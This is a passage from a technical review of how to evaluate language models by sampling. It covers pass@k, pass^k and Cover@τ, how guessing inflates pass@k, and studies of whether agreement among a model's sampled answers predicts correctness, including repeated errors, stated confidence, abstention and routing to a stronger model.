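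Real models fall between A and B. To measure where, Liu and colleagues proposed G-Pass@k, the probability that at least a given share τ of k samples are correct. As τ approaches zero, this becomes pass@k, and at τ = 1 it is pass^k. They ran each model 48 times per question on LiveMathBench, a set of competition and exam problems. The table shows results for four of the models at k = 16.

| Model | Greedy decoding | At least 8 of 16 correct | At least 12 of 16 correct | All 16 correct |
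|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 81.1% | 83.6% | 79.1% | 69.5% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 72.7% | 74.9% | 65.8% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.1% | 55.9% | 47.3% | 31.0% |
| Mistral Large | 41.6% | 39.4% | 37.1% | 32.9% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored far higher than Mistral Large on a single greedy answer but slightly lower when all 16 samples had to be correct. Like model B, Mistral Large solved fewer problems but nearly always solved the same ones. These models are old now, so the results are mainly useful as evidence that accuracy and consistency can rank real models differently.

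### The gap between pass@1 and pass@2

Subtracting pass@1 from pass@2 gives a familiar quantity. For one question:

1 − (1 − p)² − p = p − p² = p(1 − p)

This is the variance of correctness for that question, so over a whole benchmark:

pass@2 − pass@1 = average of p(1 − p)

The difference between pass@1 and pass^2 is also p − p², so pass@1 is always halfway between pass^2 and pass@2. For model A, pass^2, pass@1 and pass@2 are 25%, 50% and 75%. For model B, all three are 50%.

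For the three Codex problems with success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, the average pass@1 is 35.8% and the average pass@2 is 43.7%. The difference of 7.9 percentage points matches the average of the three variances, 0.079.

The identity also explains how models A and B can have the same pass@1. If someone picks a question at random and draws one sample, the variance of the result is pass@1 × (1 − pass@1), which is 0.25 for both models. This is the sum of the average variance within questions, where each question's variance is p(1 − p), and the variance of p between questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these prediction noise and data noise. The correlation between samples on the same question, which Bay and Yearick estimated for Llama models, is the share of the total variance that lies between questions. It is 0 for model A, because all of its variance is within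 questions, and 1 for model B, because all of its variance is between them.

Ignoring the variance between tasks makes a result look more precise than it is. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks and calculated a standard error of 0.073 for average performance on tasks of that kind. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, about a third of that.

For larger k, the gap between pass@1 and pass@k is still zero only if every success rate is 0 or 1, but questions with low success rates count for more. A question adds most to the gap when its success rate is 0.5 for k = 2, and about 0.05 for k = 100. The hardest of the three Codex problems, which Codex solved once in 200 tries on average, adds almost nothing to the gap at k = 2. At k = 100 it adds 0.39, while the easiest adds 0.10.

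Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, combine the gaps for all values of k up to a budget K:

A(K) = (pass@K − pass@1) + (pass@K − pass@2) + … + (pass@K − pass@(K−1))

At K = 2, A(K) is the average of p(1 − p). Oh and colleagues prove that, in general, it equals the average number of failed attempts before a first success, counting only questions that the model solves within the budget. With a budget of five, A(K) is about 0.81 for model A and 0 for model B. Retrying does not help B because its later attempts at a question always have the same result as the first.

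The gap between pass@1 and pass@k can also narrow when a model improves. Milletarì and Kundu compared the open-weight model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) on the Thinkingbox tasks. Its pass@1 rose in all five business settings, for instance from 48% to 62% in banking support, while its overall pass@20 hardly changed. The model mainly became more consistent on tasks it could already do sometimes.

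But a small gap between pass@k and pass^k can also come from consistent failure. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of its multi-stage analytical tasks. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass@3 of 54% and a pass^3 of 31%. On another group of 18 tasks, it never succeeded, so both figures were zero and there was no gap. Anyone who reports the gap as a measure of reliability also needs to report pass@1.

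### Counting the questions a model solves reliably

Per-question success rates contain more information than any one average of them. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) proposes plotting Cover@τ, the share of questions on which the model's success rate is at least τ. As τ rises, Cover@τ goes from counting every question the model can sometimes solve to counting only those it solves dependably.

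For model A, Cover@τ is 100% up to a threshold of 0.5 and zero above it. For model B it is 50% at every threshold above zero. The area under a Cover@τ curve always equals pass@1, which is 0.5 for both models.

Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of the same curve:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

The proof starts with a single question, whose pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This equals the integral of k(1 − τ)^(k−1) over τ from 0 to p, the range where p is at least τ. Averaging over all questions replaces that condition with the share of questions that meet it, which is Cover@τ.

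When k is 1, every threshold has the same weight. As k grows, the weight shifts towards low thresholds. With k = 5, about two thirds of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.2, and with k = 100, more than 99% falls below 0.05. Pass@100 therefore depends almost entirely on whether the model has at least a small chance of answering each question correctly. A similar calculation for pass^k gives weights of kτ^(k−1), which favor high thresholds.

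If one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k is at least as high for every k. The reverse isn't true, because a model can beat another on pass@k for every k above 1 and still have lower Cover@τ at every threshold above 0.5.

To see whether this affects real comparisons, Dragoi and colleagues applied several reinforcement-learning methods to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained. They trained it on two kinds of algebra problem and tested it on a third, integration. The table shows the starting model and three of the methods.

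| Training method | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 55.7% | 39.7% |
| GRPO | 59.7% | 66.0% | 48.7% |
| KL-Cov | 58.6% | 62.0% | 56.3% |
| PPO | 57.9% | 60.0% | 55.7% |

The three trained versions score within two points of each other on pass@1. GRPO leads on that measure and at a threshold of 0.2, but at 0.8 it is at least seven points behind both KL-Cov and PPO. On five other kinds of math problem, KL-Cov ranks first on every measure. GSPO, another method, rises from fifth of six at the low threshold to second at the high one.

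Cover@τ can be misestimated because the success rates come from a limited number of samples. With ten samples, a question with a true success rate of 0.7 would appear to reach a threshold of 0.8 about 38% of the time. G-Pass@k avoids this sharp cut-off because it measures the chance that a new batch of k samples meets the threshold.

### How guessing inflates pass@k

A program that picks one of four options at random has a pass@1 of 25%. Its pass@8 is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%, through guessing alone. On AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, random guessing gives a pass@8 of only 0.8%.

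Partial knowledge is harder to detect. A model that knows half the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest has a pass@8 of 95%. Its Cover@0.5 is 50%, which is the share of questions it actually knows. The threshold has to be well above the 25% chance rate to exclude the guessed questions. Cover@0.2 would count them all and come to 100%.

Dragoi and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a set of probability questions that had only 30 different correct answers. When they drew 8,192 samples per question, the starting Qwen model's pass@k reached 100%. Picking at random from the 30 answers would give a pass@100 of about 97%, so that score is no evidence of mathematical ability. The model did much worse on Cover@τ, which fell quickly even at modest thresholds such as 0.2.

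Dragoi and colleagues checked only the final answers, so their experiment does not prove that the model was guessing. A model that found a valid solution once in a thousand attempts would also reach a high pass@k with 8,192 samples. Their result does rule out treating pass@k at that scale as a count of the problems a model can reason through, as some researchers had done in a dispute over what post-training does to base models.

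As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of questions that the model has any chance of solving. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the sampling software cuts off improbable tokens, a model has some chance of writing any answer that fits within its length limit. Without such a cutoff, pass@k approaches 100% for every model, and models differ only in how fast they approach it. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) shows that this speed depends on how many questions have success rates close to zero, and that the unsolved share often falls as a power of k as a result.

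Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, recommend keeping k between 2 and 32 so that pass@k reflects reasoning more than repeated guessing. This range is sensible for open-ended math, but the safe range depends on how many answers are possible. One of their six benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, has four options per question, so random guessing gives a pass@32 of 99.99%.

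Changing the tasks is another solution. Oh and colleagues measured pass@k on agent benchmarks that check the model's intermediate actions as well as the outcome, so a lucky final answer is not enough to pass.

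## Benchmark tests of whether agreement predicts correctness

With an answer key, experimenters can also test whether answers with higher agreement are right more often. They sample many answers to each question, mark the most common one right or wrong, and compare accuracy across levels of agreement. Wang and colleagues did this for grade-school math. Later tests cover more models and harder questions, and in nearly all of them accuracy rises with agreement. The results differ on how steeply it rises and on whether an agreement of 0.8 means roughly an 80% chance of being right.

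### A hundred answers to each SimpleQA question

SimpleQA is OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked four models each question 100 times at temperature 1. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which write long working before they answer. For each question, they took the most frequent answer. They then sorted the questions into 30 equal groups by how often that answer appeared, and plotted the accuracy of each group.

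Accuracy rose with answer frequency for all four models. Accuracy roughly matched frequency for o1-preview, so an answer it gave 70 times out of 100 was right about 70% of the time. GPT-4o was less well calibrated than o1-preview, and each small model was less well calibrated than its larger counterpart.

This result depends partly on string matching, which can count different wordings of one answer as separate answers and so lower its measured frequency. Better grouping would raise many of the frequencies without making the answers more accurate, so the models would look more overconfident than they do in the published plot.

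The way SimpleQA's questions were chosen, however, probably makes high agreement from a related model such as GPT-4o less trustworthy than it would be on ordinary factual questions. The question writers looked at four answers from earlier OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one answer was wrong. This removed most of the questions that GPT-4 reliably gets right and kept the ones it reliably gets wrong.

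### Three measures on eleven models

Lyu and colleagues (AAAI 2025) tested a wider range of models and tasks. They drew 40 samples per question at temperature 0.4 from OpenAI's Codex, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 and from eight open models in the LLaMA, Mistral and Olmo families. Their nine datasets were four sets of math word problems, three sets of multi-step reasoning questions, a robot-planning task and a task about family relationships in short stories.

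Lyu and colleagues calculated three scores from each set of answers: agreement, the gap between the shares of the two most common answers, and the entropy-based score that is zero for an even split. For Henry's ride, these are 0.6, 0.3 and 1 − 1.30/1.58 = 0.18. They treated each score as the probability that the majority answer was right and calculated its Brier score. A lower Brier score is better, and a constant confidence of 50% gives 0.25.

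They compared these scores with three alternatives. The first was the model's stated confidence, given as a percentage or a phrase such as "highly likely". The second was the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its output. The third was P(True), the probability the model gives to the token for "yes" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether it is correct.

| Model | Agreement | Gap | Entropy score | Best rival | Constant confidence |
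|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.175 | 0.179 (P(True)) | 0.186 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.205 | 0.271 (stated) | 0.193 |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.116 | 0.154 (stated) | 0.120 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.182 | 0.252 (token probability) | 0.198 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.183 | 0.191 | 0.205 | 0.324 (token probability) | 0.229 |

All three measures beat the best rival for every model in the table, although the entropy score's lead for Codex is within the noise. Most models had few rival measures for comparison. Lyu and colleagues could not get token probabilities for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, so stated confidence was the only rival there. For the open models, token probability was the only rival they tested, to save computing time.

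The last column gives a stricter comparison, the Brier score from using the model's average accuracy as the confidence for every answer. An earlier version of the paper by Lyu and colleagues reports that GPT-4 averaged 86% across the datasets and prompts, so its baseline score is 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.120. Agreement is no better than this baseline for GPT-4, and all three measures are worse than the baseline for GPT-3.5-turbo. Agreement is clearly better than the baseline for Codex and the two open models.

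The comparison with a constant shows that GPT-4's raw agreement values were poor probabilities, but agreement may still help rank answers, which a constant cannot do. The results also varied greatly by task. GPT-4's agreement had a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.010 on one set of arithmetic problems but scored 0.443 on the family-relationship task, where always predicting 50% would have earned a much better 0.25.

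Agreement was more informative for larger models. It improved on the constant's Brier score by 0.018 for LLaMA-7B, from 0.250 to 0.232, and by 0.044 for LLaMA-70B. The constant already reflects each model's accuracy, so the larger model's better Brier score was not due only to higher accuracy.

The relationship between agreement and correctness extends beyond questions with short answers. In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao et al. (2025) found it to be common across eight datasets covering question answering, summarization and the translation of questions into database queries.

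### Ding's audit of 265,000 samples

Ding tested whether agreement still works as a confidence score on hard questions. As an assignment, 53 students in a graduate computer science course each ran one of three comparisons: GPT-4.1-nano against the larger GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-mini with and without an instruction to reason step by step, or GPT-4.1-mini against the full GPT-4.1. Each student used 25 questions from GPQA Diamond and 25 from AIME, and drew 50 samples per question under each condition at temperature 1. That makes 5,000 samples per student and 265,000 in all.

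On average, 2.5 students ran the same question under the same condition. The table shows the results for GPQA. The two rows for GPT-4.1-mini with a plain prompt differ slightly because different students ran them.

| Model and prompt | Mean agreement | Accuracy of the vote | Rank correlation | Answers with agreement of 0.8 or more | Share of these that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 50% | 50% |
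| GPT-4.1-mini, plain | 0.80 | 52% | 0.26 | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, plain (run beside GPT-4.1) | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 77% | 48% |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures whether questions with higher agreement also tend to have a correct majority answer, with 0 meaning no relationship. Across both benchmarks and all conditions, it ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4.1 on GPQA to 0.59 for GPT-4.1-mini on AIME. All twelve correlations remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

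Ding calls these correlations weak, which is fair for GPQA. The top of the range is stronger than it looks, because a correlation with a right-or-wrong outcome cannot reach 1. In the case with the correlation of 0.59, 32% of answers were right, so the maximum was about 0.81. The correlations convert to AUROCs of about 0.6 to 0.86. On AIME, where a wrong answer can be any of hundreds of integers, agreement separated GPT-4.1-mini's right and wrong answers fairly well.

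GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement on GPQA but one of the highest error rates among high-agreement answers. When at least 80% of its samples agreed, the answer was wrong in 48% of cases (95% interval 40% to 56%). Its error rate over all GPQA questions was 52%, so keeping only the high-agreement answers improved accuracy by just four percentage points. For GPT-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning, the same filter cut the error rate from 42% to 28%.

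Step-by-step reasoning also helped in Lyu and colleagues' tests, at least for the larger models. In Ding's data, it clearly raised accuracy, but its effect on the correlation between agreement and correctness was borderline on GPQA and close to zero on AIME. Much of the benefit therefore came from more correct answers, and there is only limited evidence that agreement became a better guide to which answers were correct.

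These results have several limits. The students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code. They did not record the date of their runs or the exact version of each model, so some of the variation could come from changes OpenAI made. Ding chose to emphasize the comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini after seeing earlier analyses. The main study included no reasoning models, and the GPT-4.1 family is now old. The largest model was also, unusually, no more accurate than the middle one, so the finding about GPT-4.1 may not apply to a flagship model that is clearly better than the smaller models in its family.

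To address the missing version numbers, Ding repeated part of the experiment on 48 GPQA questions with recorded model versions and a fixed prompt. Higher agreement again came without higher accuracy. Mean agreement was 0.89 for GPT-4.1 and 0.82 for GPT-4.1-mini, but both got 48% of the questions right. The differences in calibration error and rank correlation were in the same direction as before but too small to be reliable with so few questions.

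### Errors shared by students, option orders and companies

Because the students' questions overlapped, Ding could check whether the same errors recurred across students. Ding counted a question as confidently wrong if agreement was at least 0.8 and no more than 30% of the samples were correct. For GPT-4.1, 28% of the GPQA questions were confidently wrong for every student who ran them, and 50% were confidently wrong for at least one student.

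With 50 samples per run, agreement varies little by chance between runs. The main deliberate difference between students was the wording of their prompts, so the 28% of questions that were confidently wrong for every student mostly reflect errors that persisted across wordings. But there were only about 2.5 students per question, so "every student" often means two or three people. The other 22% of questions were confidently wrong for some students but not others. For those, trying several prompts could reveal uncertainty that 50 samples from one prompt would not.

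Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the benchmark. Ding found that a minority of the GPQA questions looked ambiguous or had a doubtful answer key. On such questions, a model may consistently give the right answer and still be marked wrong.

Ding shuffled the answer options in 48 GPQA questions and showed that their position explains another part of the agreement. Shuffling also lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the size of the drop is unclear. Each letter was correct on 12 of the questions, but both models chose D only about 15% of the time, whichever option was there.

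Ding then ran a small check on three models from another company, Anthropic, with ten samples per question on 48 GPQA questions.

| Model | Rank correlation | Share wrong at agreement of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.29 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.44 | 36% |

Opus had the highest mean agreement, 0.94, but was slightly less accurate than Sonnet (58% vs. 63%). Ding sees this as the same pattern found with GPT-4.1. The evidence is weak because the accuracy difference is two questions out of 48 and the intervals for the two models' correlations overlap. Ding also could not control the Claude models' temperature or turn off their internal reasoning.

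The check also compared errors between models from different companies. Of the 14 shared questions that GPT-4.1 and Sonnet both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10. Random matching that kept each model's letter preferences would have produced about five matches (38%). Haiku's errors matched GPT-4.1's to a similar degree. Opus matched GPT-4.1 on 6 of 12 questions, which could be chance. All four models got the same six questions wrong, and it is unclear how many of those have a faulty answer key.

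### Agreement compared with stated confidence

Asking a model for its confidence takes one extra sentence in the prompt, while measuring agreement takes many samples, so agreement has to predict correctness noticeably better to justify the extra computation. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found that stated confidence rose with accuracy but was consistently too high for all the models. Answer frequency was better calibrated than stated confidence, at least for o1-preview.

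On average, agreement beat stated confidence for all three OpenAI models that Lyu and colleagues tested. It was also far better at separating right answers from wrong ones on the GSM8K math problems, where its score on a standard classification measure was more than double that of stated confidence. The advantage did not hold on every dataset. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, GPT-3.5-turbo's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.329, better than the 0.411 for agreement (lower is better). Agreement is harder to use on two-option questions because wrong answers cannot spread across many options.

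Ding compared the scores directly for GPT-4.1-mini on 50 GPQA questions. Stated confidence here is the average of ten ratings from 0 to 100.

| Confidence score | Rank correlation (95% interval) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.31 (0.05 to 0.57) | 0.30 |
| Stated confidence | 0.21 (−0.10 to 0.49) | 0.32 |
| P(True) | 0.19 (−0.10 to 0.45) | 0.39 |
| Average of the three rankings | 0.30 (0.03 to 0.55) | 0.13 |

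Agreement has the highest correlation, but the intervals are so wide that the order could easily change with another 50 questions. The software could extract a stated confidence rating on only 39 of the questions. On AIME it extracted ratings for 3 out of 50, and they were nearly constant. The combined score ranked answers about as well as agreement alone and had less than half the calibration error, so a combination may be worth testing on more data.

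### Changing the temperature on forecasting questions

In theory, temperature can change agreement without changing what a model has learned. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to predict news events. The 296 questions were open-ended, such as which court would hold a rapper's first hearing. At each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, they drew ten samples per question, used a language model to group answers with the same meaning, and recorded agreement, accuracy and stated confidence.

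Agreement fell steadily from 66% at temperature 0.2 to 30% at temperature 2.0, while the average number of distinct answers per question rose from 1.9 to 3.5. Single-sample accuracy stayed within a point of 37% up to temperature 1.6, then dropped to 33% at temperature 2.0. At that setting, 8% of the outputs lacked an answer in the right format, which may account for most of the drop.

Average agreement was therefore far above single-sample accuracy at temperature 0.2 and slightly below it at temperature 2.0, so the two could have matched only at a temperature in between.

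Stated confidence stayed near 50% as temperature rose, well above the accuracy of 37%, even though the samples disagreed more and more. This makes stated confidence easier to correct than agreement. A fixed adjustment would work about equally well at every temperature up to 1.6, while agreement would need a different adjustment for each one.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) found a similar gap between consistency and correctness in a different task. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, chose phrases such as "very likely" or "unlikely" to describe sets of simulated predictions. The experiment repeated every prompt ten times at each of ten temperatures from 0 to 0.9. The models usually repeated the same phrase, but their phrases often contradicted the order of the underlying probabilities, for instance by describing a higher probability with a weaker phrase.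 Raising the temperature made the models much less consistent and slightly improved the match between phrases and probabilities.

### Ranking answers

These experiments lead to different conclusions about agreement partly because they test it for different uses. The least demanding use is ranking, which even an overconfident score can do well.

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, tested how well the entropy of a model's answers predicts its errors. They drew five samples at temperature 0.7 for each of 130 prompts. The AUROC was 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.79 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.64 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o made few errors, so its interval is wide, from 0.51 (barely above chance) to 0.77.

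The type of task mattered more than the model. The AUROC was 0.68 for math problems and 0.66 for multiple-choice questions, but 0.96 for instructions with a strict format, such as listing three colors as a JSON array. For the format tasks, however, Arana and colleagues used a program to check whether each output obeyed the instruction, then measured the spread in correctness. This method needs a verifier, and a user who has one can discard the outputs that fail. The math and multiple-choice figures are the better guide to what agreement adds when no verifier is available.

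Sarfati and colleagues found a steeper gradient in a larger forecasting model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B. They had it answer without reasoning, measured the entropy over its eight most probable answers, and split 302 questions into thirds by entropy. With reasoning turned back on, the model was right on 56% of the questions in the lowest-entropy third, 39% in the middle third and 13% in the highest. High entropy was therefore a strong sign of error, but the model was still wrong on 44% of the questions in the lowest-entropy third.

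A ranking is more useful when it puts more of the errors near the bottom. Suppose a reviewer checks every GPQA answer with an agreement below 0.8. For GPT-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning, Ding's figures imply that the reviewer would check 41% of the answers and find 61% of the errors. For GPT-4.1, the reviewer would check 23% of the answers and find 29% of the errors, which is little better than picking answers at random.

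### Reading agreement as a probability

The evidence is against reading an agreement of 0.8 as an 80% chance of being right without testing it first. On GPQA, answers with an agreement of at least 0.8 were right 52% of the time for GPT-4.1, 64% for Claude Opus 4.7, 72% for GPT-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning and 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Claude figures come from few questions and a different sampling setup, but even the two GPT models differ by 20 points.

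Users can still estimate the probability that a high-agreement answer is correct by measuring how often such answers are right on a test set with known answers. The test questions have to resemble the ones they want answered, and the model, prompt and temperature have to be the same. If 52 out of 100 high-agreement answers are right, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 42% to 62%. That is precise enough to reject a claim of 80% reliability, but not to distinguish 50% from 60%.

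The measurement has to be repeated when anything important changes. In the forecasting results, changing the temperature alone shifted agreement by tens of points. The kind of question can matter just as much. GPT-4's score was near-perfect on arithmetic but poor on family relationships.

### Deciding how many samples to draw

Agreement is a more reliable guide to when to stop sampling than to whether an answer is correct. If the first several samples all give the same answer, more samples are unlikely to change the majority vote. Stopping early then works even if that answer is wrong, because the purpose is only to get the same result as a larger vote for less money.

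Ding used the stored samples to simulate a rule that stops sampling once the answers reach a consensus. The rule used an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, a 60% reduction, and the share of wrong votes stayed at 60.3%. For GPT-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning, the reduction was 82%. The rule stops early whenever the samples agree, whether their answer is right or wrong.

A smaller fixed number of samples can also give most of the benefit. In Lyu and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5-turbo, three to five samples gave much better confidence estimates than one, and the Brier score levelled off after 15 to 20. Using fewer samples saves money, since Lyu and colleagues spent about $7,900 on GPT-4 alone to run 40 samples with each of five prompts on all nine datasets.

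Spread can also help decide whether a model needs to reason. Sarfati and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the spread of the answers that the 32B model gave without reasoning. The model answered immediately if the score was high enough and reasoned as usual otherwise. This reduced the number of generated tokens by 30% to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy. A version that relied on stated confidence did worse, because stated confidence correlated more with the difficulty of a question than with the chance that reasoning would change the answer.

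A weighted vote needs a score that separates right from wrong answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* gives the example of a score that is 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one. If the model is right at those rates, the score is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot change any vote's result because all answers to a question get the same weight. In tests with nine models and four datasets, a vote over ten samples weighted by P(True) was as accurate as an ordinary vote over 18.6 samples. A yes-or-no self-rating had the lowest calibration error of the four scores tested, but weighting by it reduced the number of samples needed by only 10%.

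Agreement can also be used to route difficult questions. A common design gives each question to a cheap model first and passes it to a more expensive one if agreement among its answers is low. Ding simulated this with the GPT-4.1 models, and the best version got 36% of the questions right, compared with 40% for GPT-4.1-mini alone and 33% for GPT-4.1 alone. Low agreement identified questions that were hard for the cheap model, but the expensive model was no better at answering them.

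## Wrong answers that repeat and right answers that vary

Agreement can be a misleading sign of correctness. It is too high when a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, as GPT-4.1 often did in Ding's GPQA data, and too low when a model gives several different answers that are all right.

### How common repeated errors are

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted repeated errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, using trivia questions from TriviaQA and science exam questions from SciQ. Whenever a model's greedy answer was wrong, they drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They classified the error as repeated if all 15 samples meant the same as the greedy answer, and as scattered otherwise.

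Larger models made far fewer scattered errors, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. An error counts as repeated only if all 15 samples give the same wrong answer, so a wrong answer with a probability of 0.95 would qualify only 46% of the time. If larger models concentrate more probability on their most likely answers, some errors would change from scattered to repeated even if those answers stayed the same.

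Unanimous answers can become more accurate even if the number of repeated errors stays the same. Suppose a small model answers 100 questions. It is unanimous on 50, of which 40 are right and 10 are wrong, and makes 30 scattered errors on the rest. A larger model is unanimous on 80, of which 70 are right and 10 are wrong, and makes 5 scattered errors on the rest. The accuracy of unanimous answers rises from 80% to 87.5%. But a reviewer who checks only the answers with some disagreement would find 75% of the small model's errors and only 33% of the larger model's.

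Reasoning has a similar double effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first, so the weights were the same in both modes. The experiment drew eight samples per problem on five benchmarks and measured how often two wrong samples for the same problem matched. (For Henry's ride, the wrong answers were 40, 40, 40 and 45. Three of the six possible pairs match, which gives 0.5.)

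Turning reasoning on raised this figure in all ten comparisons. For the 32B model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Nine of the comparisons had enough data to look only at problems on which both modes made at least two errors, and the figure rose in all nine. The increase is therefore not only due to reasoning leaving different problems unsolved.

Reasoning also prevented many errors. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The net effect of reasoning was to make agreement slightly worse as a ranking. For the 8B model, agreement's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on MATH-500 and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other four benchmarks.

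### Signals other than agreement

Tan and colleagues tested whether other signals could detect repeated errors. One was a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right. They built two test sets, one in which all the errors were scattered and one in which they were all repeated. Each set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

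| Signal | Scattered errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |

Semantic entropy performs so poorly on this test partly because of how Tan and colleagues chose the errors. They selected errors whose samples showed no spread, so the entropy of these errors is close to zero. A right answer can't have an entropy below zero, so at best it ties with such an error. Ties count as half, so the AUROC can hardly exceed 0.5, and any right answer whose samples vary lowers it further.

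The other rows are more informative because the selection did not use those signals directly. Across four models and both datasets, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 on repeated errors. Probes trained on the same dataset reached 0.75 to 0.86. A model's activations therefore contain some information about which of its consistent answers are wrong. But extracting it takes labeled examples, and the probes usually did worse on a dataset they had not been trained on.

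Weighting votes by confidence does not solve the problem, since no weighting can change a unanimous result. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than an ordinary majority vote. The weighted and ordinary votes gave the same result 98.5% of the time. An earlier finding was more encouraging, with a vote weighted by P(True) needing about half as many samples as an ordinary vote.

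### Declining to answer

A system can try to avoid errors by answering only when entropy is low. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested this policy in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, using four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on one trivia and two medical datasets. They set a target error rate, then used questions with known answers to find the highest entropy at which the system could answer and still meet it.

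Repeated errors limit how far an entropy threshold can lower the error rate. Suppose 400 out of 1,000 questions have zero entropy and the model is wrong on 60 of those 400. The system can answer all 400 with an error rate of 15%, or none of them. No threshold achieves 10%, because the 60 errors have the same entropy as the 340 right answers.

Phillips and colleagues found that entropy-based scores could not bring Ministral 8B's error rate on biomedical questions below 15% unless the model declined to answer nearly all of them. When they tuned the system to a stricter target, the error rate on new questions stayed well above that target.

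Their remedy was a probe that estimates the chance of a correct answer from the model's activations on the question. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than the probe for Llama (0.88 against 0.81), but the probe scored higher for Qwen (0.89 against 0.84). Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had zero entropy, but the probe could still give them different scores. Combining the probe with entropy generally lowered the error rate at a given share of questions answered and brought it closer to the target. The main exception was semantic entropy on the hardest medical dataset, where adding the probe did not reliably help. All the models were small and gave short answers, so the size of the problem in current frontier models is unclear.

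### Passing questions to a stronger model

High entropy can also trigger a call to a larger model. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested this with pairs of small and large Gemma models and ten samples per question. On made-up arithmetic problems, the entropy of the small model's answers predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.83 in one run and 0.87 in another.

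They then scored each problem without using the model, by multiplying its number of digits by its number of operations. This score's AUROC was 0.84 in the first run and 0.83 in the second. Entropy had mostly measured how hard the problems looked, which a few lines of code could also do.

The result on GSM8K held up under the same check. With models of 1 and 12 billion parameters, entropy had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the number of calculation steps in the reference solution. The comparison favored the step count, because a real system would not have the reference solution. A separate sample of 150 questions gave nearly the same figures, 0.86 and 0.62.

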